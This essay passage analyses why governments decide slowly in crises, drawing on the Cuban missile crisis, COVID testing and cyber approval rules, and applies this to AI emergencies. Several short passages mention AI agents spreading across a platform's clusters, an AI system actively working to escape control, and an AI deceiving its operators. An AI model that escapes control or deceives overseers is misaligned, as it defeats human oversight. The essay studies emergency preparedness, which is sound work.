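# Why governments decide slowly in a crisis, and which delays could be removed before an AI emergency

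## Where does the time go between a warning and a government's action?

Decision delay is the time between the first available warning of a crisis and the first government action that affects the crisis. It can last minutes or months. Political scientists, disaster researchers and public health officials have studied parts of it, usually for one kind of event at a time, such as a missile deployment, a hurricane or a measles outbreak. Interest has since spread to AI emergencies, which are fast-moving events in which the misuse of an AI system, or the loss of human control over it, threatens serious harm and calls for government action.

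Delay is harder to judge in a crisis than in routine work such as issuing passports. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers, 2017) describes a crisis as a serious threat combined with time pressure and deep uncertainty about what is happening and what would help. An official who holds back under those conditions may be negligent, or may have recognized, when others have not, that nobody knows what is happening. To tell which, we need to know how the time was spent.

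### Six stages

Most existing schemes for dividing up a crisis response are too coarse for that. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses detection, verification, response and recovery. China's Emergency Response Law, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), has four phases that run from prevention to reconstruction. In both schemes "response" covers everything from the first phone call to the last closed road. Boin and colleagues come closer, with early detection, "sense making", critical decisions and coordination as separate tasks for leaders. A slightly finer division gives six stages between warning and action:

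1. Detection starts when a sign of trouble exists somewhere that a person or a monitoring system could see it. It ends when somebody records it as a possible problem.
2. Working out what is happening starts with that record. It ends when analysts have an account good enough to act on: what the threat is, how large it is and what is causing it.
3. Escalation starts when the people holding the warning conclude that they lack the power to deal with it. It ends when the warning reaches someone who has that power.
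4. Coordination starts when that person brings in other government bodies, and ends when they have settled who will do what.
5. Authorization starts when a specific action goes to the lawyers and officials who must approve it, and ends when someone with the legal power gives the order.
6. Execution starts with the order and ends when the action first affects the crisis.

Real crises don't always follow the order of the list. Officials can escalate a warning before they understand it, and a coordination meeting can send everyone back to working out what is happening. In Boin and colleagues' account of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators quickly noticed the warning signal but misread it, and kept applying the remedy for a different problem. The lost time and much of the danger came after detection, at the stage of interpreting the signal.

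Public health has some of the best data on response times because several countries now measure themselves against the 7-1-7 target, which is to detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible health authority within 1 day, and complete seven early response actions within 7 more days. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The median times were 6 days to detect, 0 to notify and 8 to complete the response. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) found medians of 6, 0 and 7 days across 134 events in Liberia.

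In a typical outbreak, passing the message on took less than a day, and nearly all the time went into noticing the problem and then dealing with it. That is some reason to doubt reforms that consist mainly of a faster hotline. But the slowest notification among the 41 events took 24 days, and the figures have limits. The five countries chose those events by hand, and mpox accounted for 81 of the 134 events in Liberia. Detection time is also measured from emergence, often the first patient's first symptoms, when there may have been no warning to miss. And notification here means telling a health authority, which is much quicker than reaching a head of government.

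### The critical path

The lengths of the stages add up to the total only if each stage can start only after the previous one ends. When some work runs in parallel, the total depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. *Best Practice 6*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guidance, gives an example from house building. Builders spend 6 days laying floors, then 2 installing kitchen cabinets and 3 setting plumbing fixtures, for a total of 11 days. The laundry room cabinets take 1 day and can be installed at the same time as the kitchen ones, so they can slip by a day without delaying the house. Schedulers call that spare day "float".

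The timetable below applies the same method to a government. It is invented, and its numbers are round to make the arithmetic easy.

| Step (invented example) | Starts at hour | Ends at hour | Hours taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Working out what is happening | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| Escalation | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Coordination between agencies | 30 | 44 | 14 |
| Authorization: legal check, alongside coordination | 30 | 40 | 10 |
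| Authorization: final approval | 44 | 48 | 4 |
| Execution | 48 | 60 | 12 |

The critical path runs through every step except the legal check, and it takes 60 hours. Escalation takes 6 of those hours, or a tenth. Doubling the speed of escalation would cut the response to 57 hours, and making it instant would cut it to 54. In general, if a step takes a fraction p of the critical path's total time, making it k times faster saves p × (1 − 1/k) of that total, which can never exceed p.

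Some improvements save no time. The legal check has 4 hours of float, so abolishing it would leave the total at 60 hours. Other improvements help only up to a point. If the agencies cut their coordination from 14 hours to 4, the response gets only 4 hours faster, because it then has to wait for the legal check. GAO warns managers that the critical path changes as steps get shorter or longer, and that an important activity is not necessarily on it.

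Another way to save time is to start a step earlier. If the monitoring team alerts senior officials at hour 6, while the analysts are still at work, escalation runs alongside the analysis and no longer adds to the total time. The response then takes 54 hours without anyone working faster. The drawback is that senior officials hear about a lot of false alarms.

How much harm saving time prevents also depends on when the damage happens. If the damage in the example doubled every 6 hours, finishing at hour 54 instead of hour 60 would cut the time by a tenth and halve the damage. Saving the same 6 hours would help far less if the damage had already happened.

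### Slow decisions, slow execution and deliberate waiting

The first five stages lead up to an order, and execution carries it out. People often blame the decision when the execution was slow. In the outbreaks that Bochner and colleagues reviewed, responders began at least one action within a day of notification in 33 of 41 cases. Finishing all seven took a median of 8 days. When officials listed what had held up the response, 9 of the 56 obstacles concerned money and other resources, 7 concerned shortages of protective equipment or countermeasures such as vaccines, and only 4 concerned coordination between agencies. A quicker minister does not fill an empty storeroom. (Another 7 obstacles concerned laboratory confirmation, which is really part of working out what is happening, so the 8 days were not all execution.)

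Some delay is deliberate. Someone who could act waits because they expect to learn something worth more than the time lost. The Cuban missile crisis is the standard example. On 16 October 1962, the day President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles, he supposed that the alternatives were "to go in by air and wipe them out" or to disable the weapons some other way, according to University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. His advisers then spent most of a week on six options, according to the political scientist Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968). Allison reports that the Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, and that a strike large enough to be safe meant at least 500 sorties. Kennedy chose a naval blockade.

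Allison returned to that week fifty years later, in the Christian Science Monitor's *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis*. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, had no doubt that if the president had been forced to choose in the first 48 hours, he would have chosen an air strike followed by an invasion. Washington did not know that the Soviet commander in Cuba had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons. Kennedy's opinion about a decision nobody had to make proves little about what the president would have done. The record of the discussions is better evidence that the week helped, since the air strike had lost much of its appeal by the end of it. The delay also let Soviet crews keep building.

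Officials face the same choice more often with hurricanes. In *Community Response to Hurricane Threat*, a study based on post-storm records, local officials' delays in issuing evacuation warnings spread over 85 hours, though most fell within a 40-hour window. Nearly 30% of jurisdictions warned residents to evacuate before the National Hurricane Center issued its hurricane warning. The spread alone doesn't show which officials were dithering and which were waiting for a better forecast. Waiting has value because forecasts improve as a storm approaches, but slow preparation forces officials to decide early, on poorer evidence. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) explains that towns able to prepare faster can decide later, on better information, and expect lower total costs from preparation and damage.

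### Three ways to explain a delay

Allison's 1968 paper also introduced the best-known vocabulary for explaining what governments do. He set out three models and compared them to three ways of watching a chess game in which the viewer sees only the moves.

In Model I, the rational actor model, the analyst treats a nation as a single player that picks the best means to its goals. On this view, the week in October 1962 was a careful search among options, and a government that responds slowly has generally chosen to do so.

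The organizational process model (Model II) treats government action as the output of large organizations following standard operating procedures, which are rules set in advance for handling recurring tasks. These procedures let hundreds of people act together, but Allison thought they also made organizations sluggish in unusual cases.

In the bureaucratic politics model (Model III), government action results from bargaining among officials with different interests and powers. These officials share control and bargain over each step, which takes time.

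Allison wanted to explain why governments do what they do, and speed was a side issue for him. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the 1999 edition of Allison's book, Bernstein accepts that the book was influential but argues that the new edition fails to explain the missile crisis and leaves some of the original's conceptual problems unresolved. It seems safer to use Allison's models as a guide to where to look for lost time than as proven explanations of it.

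Five common sources of delay are routines, bargaining between agencies, veto players (people or bodies whose consent a change of policy requires), long escalation chains and missing legal authority. They act at different stages. Routines matter most in detection, in working out what is happening and in execution. Bargaining slows coordination, long chains slow escalation, and veto players and missing legal authority mostly hold up authorization. The outbreak data fit the idea that each stage has its own obstacles. In the five-country review, the most common obstacle to detection was health workers not suspecting the disease, while the most common obstacle to notification was a failure to report, so a remedy for one would not help with the other.

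Delays matter more with AI because AI systems can do a great deal in hours, while officials designed many government procedures for events that unfold over days. The 7-1-7 target, which is ambitious by public health standards, allows 15 days from the emergence of an outbreak to a completed early response. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents spread through several of the AI platform's internal computer clusters over a single weekend in July 2026. Schneier's *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026) identifies the agents as OpenAI's. Gruetzemacher forecasts that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, though the same framework also covers slow dangers, such as a society gradually coming to depend on AI too much to switch it off. A procedure that works well for measles could finish after a fast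 AI emergency is over.

### Designable and structural delay

A delay is designable if preparation before the crisis could remove or greatly shorten it without removing the function it serves. Structural delays remain even after preparation, because they come from a lack of evidence, constitutional checks, the time needed to carry out physical work, or dependence on others.

A current contact list could save a duty officer three hours of finding out whom to call, and nothing would be lost. A government could also save the three hours a judge spends deciding whether it may seize a company's computers, but it would have to give up the judge's review. Many steps contain both kinds of delay. In the invented timetable, lawyers could work out a year in advance which statutes might apply, but they could not decide whether the facts of a particular crisis satisfy those statutes until the crisis happened.

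Some of the delay in reaching agreement between governments could also be removed in advance. Chatham House, the London policy institute, points out that international organizations can activate existing protocols without waiting for states to reach a consensus, and suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI. That would remove one round of negotiation during the crisis, but governments could still withhold evidence.

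Gruetzemacher makes a similar distinction for AI incidents. For accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, the proposal is automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock markets. For an AI system that is actively working to escape control, the proposal is a series of escalating measures that officials verify and authorize as they go. The strongest measures, such as shutting down power grids, could do catastrophic damage themselves, so the time spent on authorization protects people from a terrible mistake.

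The hard part of the test is agreeing on what a step is for. Officials who would lose their say over a decision if the step were removed will call it a safeguard, and sometimes they will be right. The way to check is to look at whether the step has caught problems such as false alarms or unlawful orders in past crises, and whether anything else would have caught them.

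## Why do agencies act by routine, and when does that cost time?

In Allison's comparison, agencies act by routine for much the same reason as a football team. Each player carries out his part of a rehearsed play, and the quarterback only picks the play. Under the organizational process model (Model II), a president in a crisis is in roughly the same position as the quarterback. He can choose among the things his organizations already know how to do, but he has little chance of teaching them a new one within hours.

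### The organizational process model

The model starts from the division of labor among agencies. In Washington, the State Department handles diplomacy, the Defense Department war and the CIA intelligence, and each has enough power to do much of its work without asking the others. This lets specialists give their part of a problem far closer attention than a president could. But they tend to see only that part, and few crises fall within one agency's duties.

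Allison argues that when standard operating procedures suit the work, an agency does better on average by following them than the same people would by thinking through every case afresh. But agencies that rely on them handle unusual cases poorly, which is a bigger problem for a government in a crisis than for a passport office.

Large operations need many procedures rehearsed together. Allison calls such a set of procedures a program, and an agency's stock of programs is its repertoire. The repertoire is always limited, and nobody can change it much during a crisis. In 1914 Tsar Nicholas II could mobilize the whole Russian army or none of it, because the army had no program for mobilizing part.

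In October 1962, President Kennedy wanted to know whether a small, precise air strike could destroy the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Air Force planners already had contingency plans for attacking Cuba, and they classed the missiles as "mobile", which in their view made heavy bombing necessary. Civilian experts looked into this only in the second week of the crisis, when they found that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days. The small strike then became a serious option.

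Staff look for something new only when no routine fits. Even then, they start near the symptom of the problem and move on to small changes in what they already do. They prepare for a few standard scenarios and don't try to estimate the odds of everything else. Big changes usually follow a failure that nobody can deny, so on this view the best predictor of what an organization will do next is what it is doing now.

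Some of Allison's examples come from Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor. The commander of the Pacific Fleet had received a war warning and several other signs of trouble, yet the Navy followed the same routine on 7 December 1941 as it had the day before. American forces in the Philippines had nine hours' warning of the Japanese attack there. General MacArthur had earlier ordered the heavy bombers to a safer airfield, but nobody had moved them, and the Army had kept reinforcing the island, which it knew how to do. More warning would have been of little use because these forces had not rehearsed a response to it.

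Allison expanded the paper into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971. The 1999 edition, which he wrote with Philip Zelikow, renamed Model II "organization behavior", as Bernstein notes. Agencies may also shape a leader's choices on purpose. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) quotes a passage on agencies that offer one real option between two extremes.

### Who would fly over western Cuba?

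Allison's main example of lost time concerns the U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane. In the autumn of 1962 it was the best way to find out whether the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Allison says officials decided on 4 October to send a U-2 over the west of the island, but the plane did not fly there until 14 October.

Allison attributed the ten-day delay in the U-2 flight over Cuba largely to a dispute over who should fly it. Defense officials preferred a uniformed Air Force officer to a CIA agent in case Cuban defenses shot the plane down. The CIA replied that this was an intelligence mission and that its own U-2s were better at evading missiles. The State Department pressed for something less risky, such as a drone. The Air Force won on 9 October, but its pilots then had to learn to fly the CIA's planes. Allison called the delay nearly inevitable, since many jobs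 fall between agencies and vigorous agencies try to expand.

Later evidence puts most of the delay somewhere else. The journalist and historian Holland (2005), in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, worked from CIA records that were secret when Allison wrote. One of them was an internal review that the CIA officer Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, completed a month after the flight. Together they give this sequence:

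| Date in 1962 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August | A U-2 photographs western Cuba and finds anti-aircraft missile sites |
| 10 September | The White House and State Department restrict further flights |
| About 17 September | The first equipment for nuclear missiles reaches San Cristóbal, in the west |
| 1–3 October | CIA analysts mark San Cristóbal as a suspected missile site and ask for photographs |
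| 4 October | Senior officials discuss the restrictions and ask for a report |
| 7 October | The last of the restricted flights takes place |
| 9 October | Kennedy approves one flight over the west |
| 12 October | The Air Force takes control of the mission |
| 14 October | The flight takes place |
| 15 October | Photo analysts identify the missiles |

A U-2 could have photographed the equipment 27 days before one did. The dispute over pilots that Allison describes could explain at most ten of those days, and probably far fewer. On 4 October officials had not yet decided to fly. They had asked the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the country's spy satellites, for a wider plan by 9 October, so they would have waited those five days with or without a quarrel over pilots.

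Bad weather then ruled out a flight from 10 to 12 October. Lehman saw no reason to think that the handover to the Air Force delayed the mission, and his denial is more believable because the CIA had just lost the job and had a strong motive to blame the change. Holland counts the Air Force pilot's training as a cause, along with the weather. But the two overlapped at least partly, since the Air Force history *Short of War* records that Strategic Air Command contacted its U-2 wing on 11 October. The handover may have delayed the flight by a day.

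The longer delay began with a deliberate decision. A U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory on 30 August, and another had gone down over China in early September. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, feared that losing one over Cuba would cause an international uproar, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, supported him. On 10 September they got the CIA to replace two long flights across the island with four more cautious ones. Two would stay offshore and two would briefly enter Cuban airspace, but none would cross western Cuba.

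Routine then made that decision take longer to carry out. The CIA did not launch a U-2 if forecasters expected more than 25 percent cloud cover, because permission to fly was too valuable to waste. Kennedy also wanted the agency to finish its approved flights before it asked for new ones. Both rules were sensible, but four flights needed more clear days than two. Lehman counted 26 days from the first possible flight date to the last flight, and the weather was bad on 20 of them.

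Another sensible rule kept the suspicion from spreading. In mid-August a senior CIA official told analysts not to publish reports of missile bases in Cuba until the photographic center had checked them. The agency was strict because its files held 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962, all of them false or mistaken. But by late September analysts were waiting for photographs of an area that no plane was allowed to cross, and few if any of them had clearance to know about the restriction.

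Lehman also found a gap of 7 to 10 days between analysts connecting the key reports and the meeting on 9 October. He blamed approval procedures that officials had designed years earlier for flights over the Soviet Union, for which they had time to write elaborate justifications. This delay supports Model II better than the quarrel over pilots does, because people were following a procedure that suited a different situation. Officials dropped the procedure once they had seen the photographs.

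Lehman's review probably understates how much of the delay began in the White House. In a cover note, he mentions his attempt to "write around the President's role".

Allison's evidence has other weak spots. He repeats speculation that an Air Force U-2 lost power over Cuba on 9 October, but neither Lehman nor Holland records such a flight. He also credits a military intelligence officer, Colonel Wright, with spotting the suspicious area from the pattern of anti-aircraft sites. In Holland's version, CIA officers had marked the area from an agent's report, and they asked Wright to make the request because they thought the White House distrusted the CIA. Allison was right that routines caused delays in 1962, but he misidentified which routines were responsible. These errors make it easier to accept Bernstein's objection that even the 1999 edition fails to explain the missile crisis.

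### The coronavirus test of February 2020

American health officials also lost weeks at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, this time because a routine relied on a single supplier. In a new outbreak, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) normally designs a test and ships kits to state public health laboratories, as it did in the 2009 influenza pandemic.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the CDC's coronavirus test for emergency use on 4 February 2020, and the first kits went out within days. By 8 February state laboratories were finding that the test could give false positives. CDC scientists later traced these to synthetic viral material that had contaminated one component of the kits and to a design flaw that let another component produce false signals on its own.

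Hospital and university laboratories could have filled some of the gap. The FDA normally let them use tests they had built themselves without reviewing each one. The government had declared an emergency partly so that new tests could reach patients sooner, but the declaration slowed these laboratories down, because the FDA now expected them to obtain an emergency authorization before they tested anyone.

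On 26 February the CDC and FDA let state laboratories run the test without the component causing most of the trouble. On 29 February the FDA also allowed qualified laboratories to start using tests they had validated themselves, provided they applied for authorization within 15 business days. By then, three weeks had passed since the first complaints. The FDA could change the policy itself, without Congress changing the law.

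The FDA still had good reason to check tests, as the faults in the CDC's own kit showed. In March the FDA let companies sell antibody tests without authorization, and so many proved unreliable that it tightened the rule in May. The policy of 29 February was better designed. Laboratories still had to submit to review, but they could use their tests on patients' samples while the reviewers worked, so the review no longer delayed testing.

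### Hawaii's 38 minutes

At 8:07 on the morning of 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency mistakenly warned people across the state that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An investigation by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates emergency alerts, reported in April that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill during a shift change, using a recorded message that included the words "this is not a drill". The officer at the terminal reported believing it. The agency let one person send an alert alone, and the software required only that the same person confirm it.

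The governor knew by 8:09 that there was no missile. At 8:12 staff canceled the alert, which stopped it from going to more phones but did not notify the people who had already received it. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20. The correction to phones and broadcasters went out at 8:45.

About 36 of the 38 minutes therefore passed after the governor knew the truth. The agency had a procedure for warning the public of a missile but none for retracting the warning. Staff had to work out which kind of alert they could use, consult federal officials and write the message, while people sheltered in bathtubs and storm drains. Allison's model is mostly about organizations with the wrong routine, but this delay came from not having one.

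The agency later prepared a correction message and required a second person to confirm each alert. The prepared message could save perhaps half an hour after another false alarm. Confirmation slightly delays every alert, including a real one, but that seems worthwhile because it makes a false alert less likely.

### The case for routines

Bendor and Hammond think that scholars have taken too bleak a lesson from Model II, and that Allison encouraged them to. The organization theorists he drew on had a much more favorable view of routines. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of that theory, compared routines to habits. A fire company trains so that its members can react at once to a fast-changing situation and save their attention for whatever is new about it.

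Allison's book begins by imagining a perfectly rational decision-maker, and any real organization looks clumsy by comparison. Bendor and Hammond suggest it is fairer to compare people of ordinary ability who have routines with the same people without them. They ask how well the United States could have found the missiles or run the blockade in 1962 if it had had to invent every procedure on the spot.

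On 14 October 1962, Major Richard Heyser took 928 photographs over Cuba in six minutes. The film went to Suitland, Maryland, for processing and reached the photographic center in Washington the next morning, where four analysts identified the missiles before 4 p.m. Kennedy heard on 16 October. Officials had needed almost four weeks to get a camera over San Cristóbal, but the intelligence agencies, which had done the same job after every earlier flight, needed two days to take the pictures, interpret them and tell the president.

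Division of labor also saves time directly, because an agency can have different people work on different parts of a problem at once. This works only if the parts can be handled separately, and it cannot speed up a single approval that everyone else is waiting for.

Organizations can also guard against failure by having several teams attempt the same task. Bendor and Hammond cite the Navy's Polaris missile program, which assigned separate teams to one key component. If each of n teams has an independent chance p of finishing in time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Three teams with a 60 percent chance each would have about a 94 percent chance of at least one success.

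The coronavirus test shows why independence matters. Dozens of state laboratories received test kits in February 2020, but the kits shared one design and one source, so the fault affected all the laboratories at once. Hospital and university laboratories with their own tests would have been much closer to independent teams, but the authorization rule kept most of them from testing.

In their other main argument, Bendor and Hammond show that simple rules can produce complicated behavior. Chess, for example, has only six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, but nobody will ever play every possible game. This is a point of theory, and they do not claim that any particular agency behaves that way. It weakens Allison's forecast that an organization will do tomorrow roughly what it does today, but it has less to do with speed, because an agency that is hard to predict can still act late.

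### When a routine fits

A routine speeds up a response when the event resembles one that staff have rehearsed and they can recognize it quickly, as photo analysts could in 1962. The same routine can produce a fast mistake if nobody checks that the event is real, as happened in Hawaii.

Routines cause delay when a rule stays in force after the conditions it was written for have changed, or when two reasonable rules block each other. The people following these rules may each be doing their jobs well. Analysts who wanted photographs before they published, and officials who kept reconnaissance planes away from anti-aircraft missiles, were both being careful. Someone had to know about both rules to notice the conflict, and secrecy made that harder.

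Much of the time then goes into discovering that the routine doesn't fit and finding someone who may set it aside. Kennedy gave blanket permission for U-2 flights on 16 October, after photographs had shown the missiles in Cuba. The FDA changed its policy three weeks after the first complaints about the kits. Neither step needed new technology or a new law, so planning could have prevented a good part of both delays. When an agency writes new routines for AI emergencies, it could also decide in advance who may suspend a rule and on what evidence.

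The standard of evidence should not be too low. If the CIA had dropped its demand for photographs a year earlier, it could have sent the White House 211 false reports of missile activity in Cuba, and the president might have paid less attention to the accurate report about San Cristóbal.

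## Why do agencies facing the same emergency take so long to agree?

Even when every agency has routines that suit a crisis, they can lose days because they want different things done and none has the power to act alone. In Allison's bureaucratic politics model (Model III), officials settle such disagreements by bargaining.

### Who bargains, and over what

In this model a player is a person in a job. The main players in Washington are the president, the heads of the big departments and their close staff. Lower officials push proposals up to them, and members of Congress or journalists join in on particular issues.

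An official's job largely determines what they can do. A secretary of state has to advise the president, negotiate with foreign governments, answer to Congress and stand up for the State Department, all at once. Giving way to the Defense Department on one question may please the president but lose the secretary the loyalty of the diplomats. Officials also have a stake in the outcome because it can affect the national interest as they see it, their agency's standing and their own careers. Their power depends on their formal authority and expertise, how well they use them, and what other officials think of them. A public defeat weakens an official in the next dispute, so officials are selective about which disputes they pursue.

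Allison uses the phrase "where you stand depends on where you sit" to say that officials' views tend to follow from the posts they hold. His example is a dispute over the B-36 bomber. An admiral called the plane a bad gamble with national security, while the Air Force secretary said it could destroy targets that armies might need years to reach. Neither view surprised anyone, given the post each man held. Allison thought posts predicted views most reliably on budgets and weapons purchases, and he expected personality and past commitments to make prediction harder on other issues.

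Bargaining follows regular channels, which Allison calls circuits. A circuit determines which officials take part, when they join and which department carries out the decision. When an embassy asks for instructions, for example, the State Department clears its reply with Defense and the White House.

Allison did not measure how long any of this takes, but the model includes three things that could explain the delay. Several people share power, so each has to persuade the others. They also disagree about when to decide. A junior official who is sure of the answer wants a decision now, while the president gains by keeping options open until the facts are clearer. And the same few people have hundreds of other issues to deal with.

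Bargaining can also speed up decisions. Deadlines force a choice, and officials who hesitate may lose the chance to influence it, so they sometimes commit themselves before they know enough.

The result can be one that no player would have chosen. The compromise of 10 September 1962 between the CIA and the State Department, which kept U-2s away from western Cuba, looks like an example.

### From working group to president

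The United States has a permanent process for handling these disputes. Congress created the National Security Council in 1947 to advise the president on matters that involve more than one department. Presidents since George H. W. Bush have used roughly the same hierarchy of committees beneath it.

A question usually starts in a working group, where specialists from State, Defense, Justice, the intelligence agencies and any other department with a stake in it write up the facts and options. If they agree, and their departments already have the power to act, they can settle the matter there. Otherwise the paper goes to the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials. The next step is the Principals Committee, where cabinet secretaries meet under the national security adviser without the president. Whatever they can't settle goes to the president, either at a full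 National Security Council meeting or in a memo with their recommendations.

Junior officials settle the easy questions and pass the disputed ones up to more senior officials. At each level, someone has to write a new paper and find a free hour in the diaries of busier people.

Much of the time goes into clearance, in which each member of the working group takes the draft back to their department for approval. Lawyers, regional experts and press officers there may all want changes, and one department's change can reopen a sentence that another had accepted. A department whose staff or equipment the plan depends on can also delay it by asking for more study, even though no department has a formal veto.

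Officials also lose time deciding who is in charge. They can settle this in advance for the kinds of crisis they have thought of. PPD-41, a 2016 presidential directive, names the lead agencies for a major cyber incident in the United States. It was among the policies the Trump administration planned to re-examine, according to ThreatBeat's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*. Such a directive prevents a dispute over who leads only if the crisis fits its definitions. An AI system that is attacking computers, moving money and deceiving its operators at once might fall under several directives or none.

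Secrecy also delays agreement. Officials without clearance for a program can't comment on a plan that uses it, so they may learn of the plan late and object late. The analysts who didn't know about the restrictions on U-2 flights in 1962 were in a similar position. Clearing more people in advance would help, but it would increase the risk of leaks.

A president can also bypass the usual interagency process. Kennedy did so in October 1962 with the ExCom, a group of advisers that brought department heads, White House aides and a few trusted outsiders into one room.

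### The arithmetic of joint action

The best-known calculation of how much each extra agreement hinders a program comes from *Implementation* (1973), a study by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky of a federal program to create jobs in Oakland, California. Almost everyone involved agreed that the program was a good idea, but after years of work and a lot of spending it had achieved almost nothing useful (O'Toole, 2004, *The Theory–Practice Issue in Policy Implementation Research*).

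Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that the program needed, so it could fail even if nobody was hostile to it. If each agreement had an independent 99 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that all 70 would succeed is about 49 percent. At 95 percent each, it falls below 3 percent.

The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that officials who hear "no" can ask again. The table shows how much asking again helps if every try has the same independent chance of success.

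| Chance of success on each try | All 70 succeed at the first try | All 70 succeed within two tries | All 70 succeed within three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% | 99% |
| 90% | Under 0.1% | 49% | 93% |

If officials keep trying after each refusal, a program that would probably have failed will probably succeed, but late. With a 95 percent chance of agreement on each attempt, they should expect between three and four refusals before they reach 70 agreements. If each refusal takes a week to resolve, and the agreements have to come one after another, refusals add about 26 days. That delay is easily manageable for a jobs program but too long for an emergency response.

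Bowen suggested other ways to improve the odds. Officials can ask for less, or package several clearances together so that they need fewer separate agreements. They can also approach likely supporters first and use that support to win over the rest.

The 99 and 95 percent figures are illustrations, not measurements. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of how programs are carried out. Agreements are rarely independent, and Alexander thought success might even require organizations to depend on one another. O'Toole is also skeptical, and puts "demonstrate" in quotation marks when describing what the calculation seemed to do.

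The formula may be more useful for deadlines. Suppose a crisis team sends a draft order to ten offices at once, and each has a 95 percent chance of answering within an hour. The team has only a 60 percent chance of hearing from all ten within that hour. With two offices, the chance rises to 90 percent. Asking every office at once is still faster than asking them in turn, but the team has to wait for the slowest one.

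A 2026 US presidential memorandum on fighting cybercrime puts a program under two executive directors, one designated by the attorney general and the other by the secretary of homeland security. According to Mayer Brown (2026), both must approve each package of operations in writing. Naming the two people in advance removes any doubt about who has to sign, although either can still stop an operation.

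### Who approves a military cyber operation?

The United States tried a larger redesign in 2018, when it changed how the armed forces get permission to attack or disrupt foreign computer networks.

President Obama had set the earlier rules in October 2012 in Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20). Officials from several departments reviewed each proposal, and offensive and defensive operations outside American networks needed the president's approval, according to C4ISRNET. PPD-20 defined an operation's "significant consequences" to include deaths, retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to property, foreign policy or the economy, according to the copy at the National Security Archive. An emergency exception let a department head act against an imminent threat or an attack in progress when there was no time to reach the president.

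In August 2018 President Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which allowed the president to delegate defined powers to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations. Gary Corn, then the top lawyer at Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, told CyberScoop that the Defense Department no longer had to return to the White House for each case (*State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops*).

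Other agencies kept some part in the process. CyberScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says* reports that Grant Schneider, a senior White House cybersecurity official, called the process "far more streamlined" but said it still let agencies deliberate with one another.

Agencies struggled even to agree on the new rules. John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, wrote that the interagency process had been "frozen solid". By his account, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies wanted to keep their hold over the Pentagon. He says the Pentagon wanted no oversight and infuriated the others by refusing to compromise. Bolton advocated the change, but his criticism of the Pentagon makes his account more believable.

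Most of the evidence that approvals got faster comes from people who wanted faster approvals. In April 2019 an anonymous senior defense official told reporters that the number of operations in eight to ten years under the old process was "less than two fingers", and that there had been many more in the months since August 2018. If the official was even roughly right, the change was large.

It is weak evidence about speed, though. PPD-20 had been in force for less than six years when Trump replaced it, so the official's eight to ten years must include time under an earlier process. Cyber Command's teams also reached full strength in 2018, and Congress passed a law that year which laid the groundwork for NSPM-13, so the command would probably have done more under any rules. No official has published the number of days from proposal to approval before and after the change, which would settle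 the matter.

Later figures don't show how long anyone waited for permission either. Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026), for example, gives a total number of missions. Secrecy made outside checks even harder. Congress did not see NSPM-13 for more than a year after it took effect, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*.

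The strongest argument against delegation is that an operation can affect countries that have no part in the conflict. A Russian group may run its attacks from a server in a friendly country without that government's knowledge. If Cyber Command disables the server, the State Department has to deal with the angry ally, so the department wanted more say over whether to warn the ally first.

Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, proposed that the more an operation might damage relations, destroy things or set a precedent for other countries, the more senior its reviewers should be. Corn accepted that warning third countries was not always a problem, but objected that case-by-case decisions at the White House would defeat the purpose of delegating.

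In spring 2022 the Biden White House brokered an agreement that gave the State Department more ability to monitor and comment on these warnings. The president had not yet signed it when CyberScoop reported it. Mark Montgomery, a former Senate aide who had helped write the 2018 law, warned that nobody would know whether the change had gone too far until an operation went badly.

The same difficulty affects the case for delegation. There is little public evidence of operations that came too late, or of bad operations that reviewers stopped. NSPM-13 probably shortened approvals, because operations no longer routinely had to wait for a White House decision. How many days it saved and what harm the old reviews had been preventing are unknown.

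### Can't the president just overrule them?

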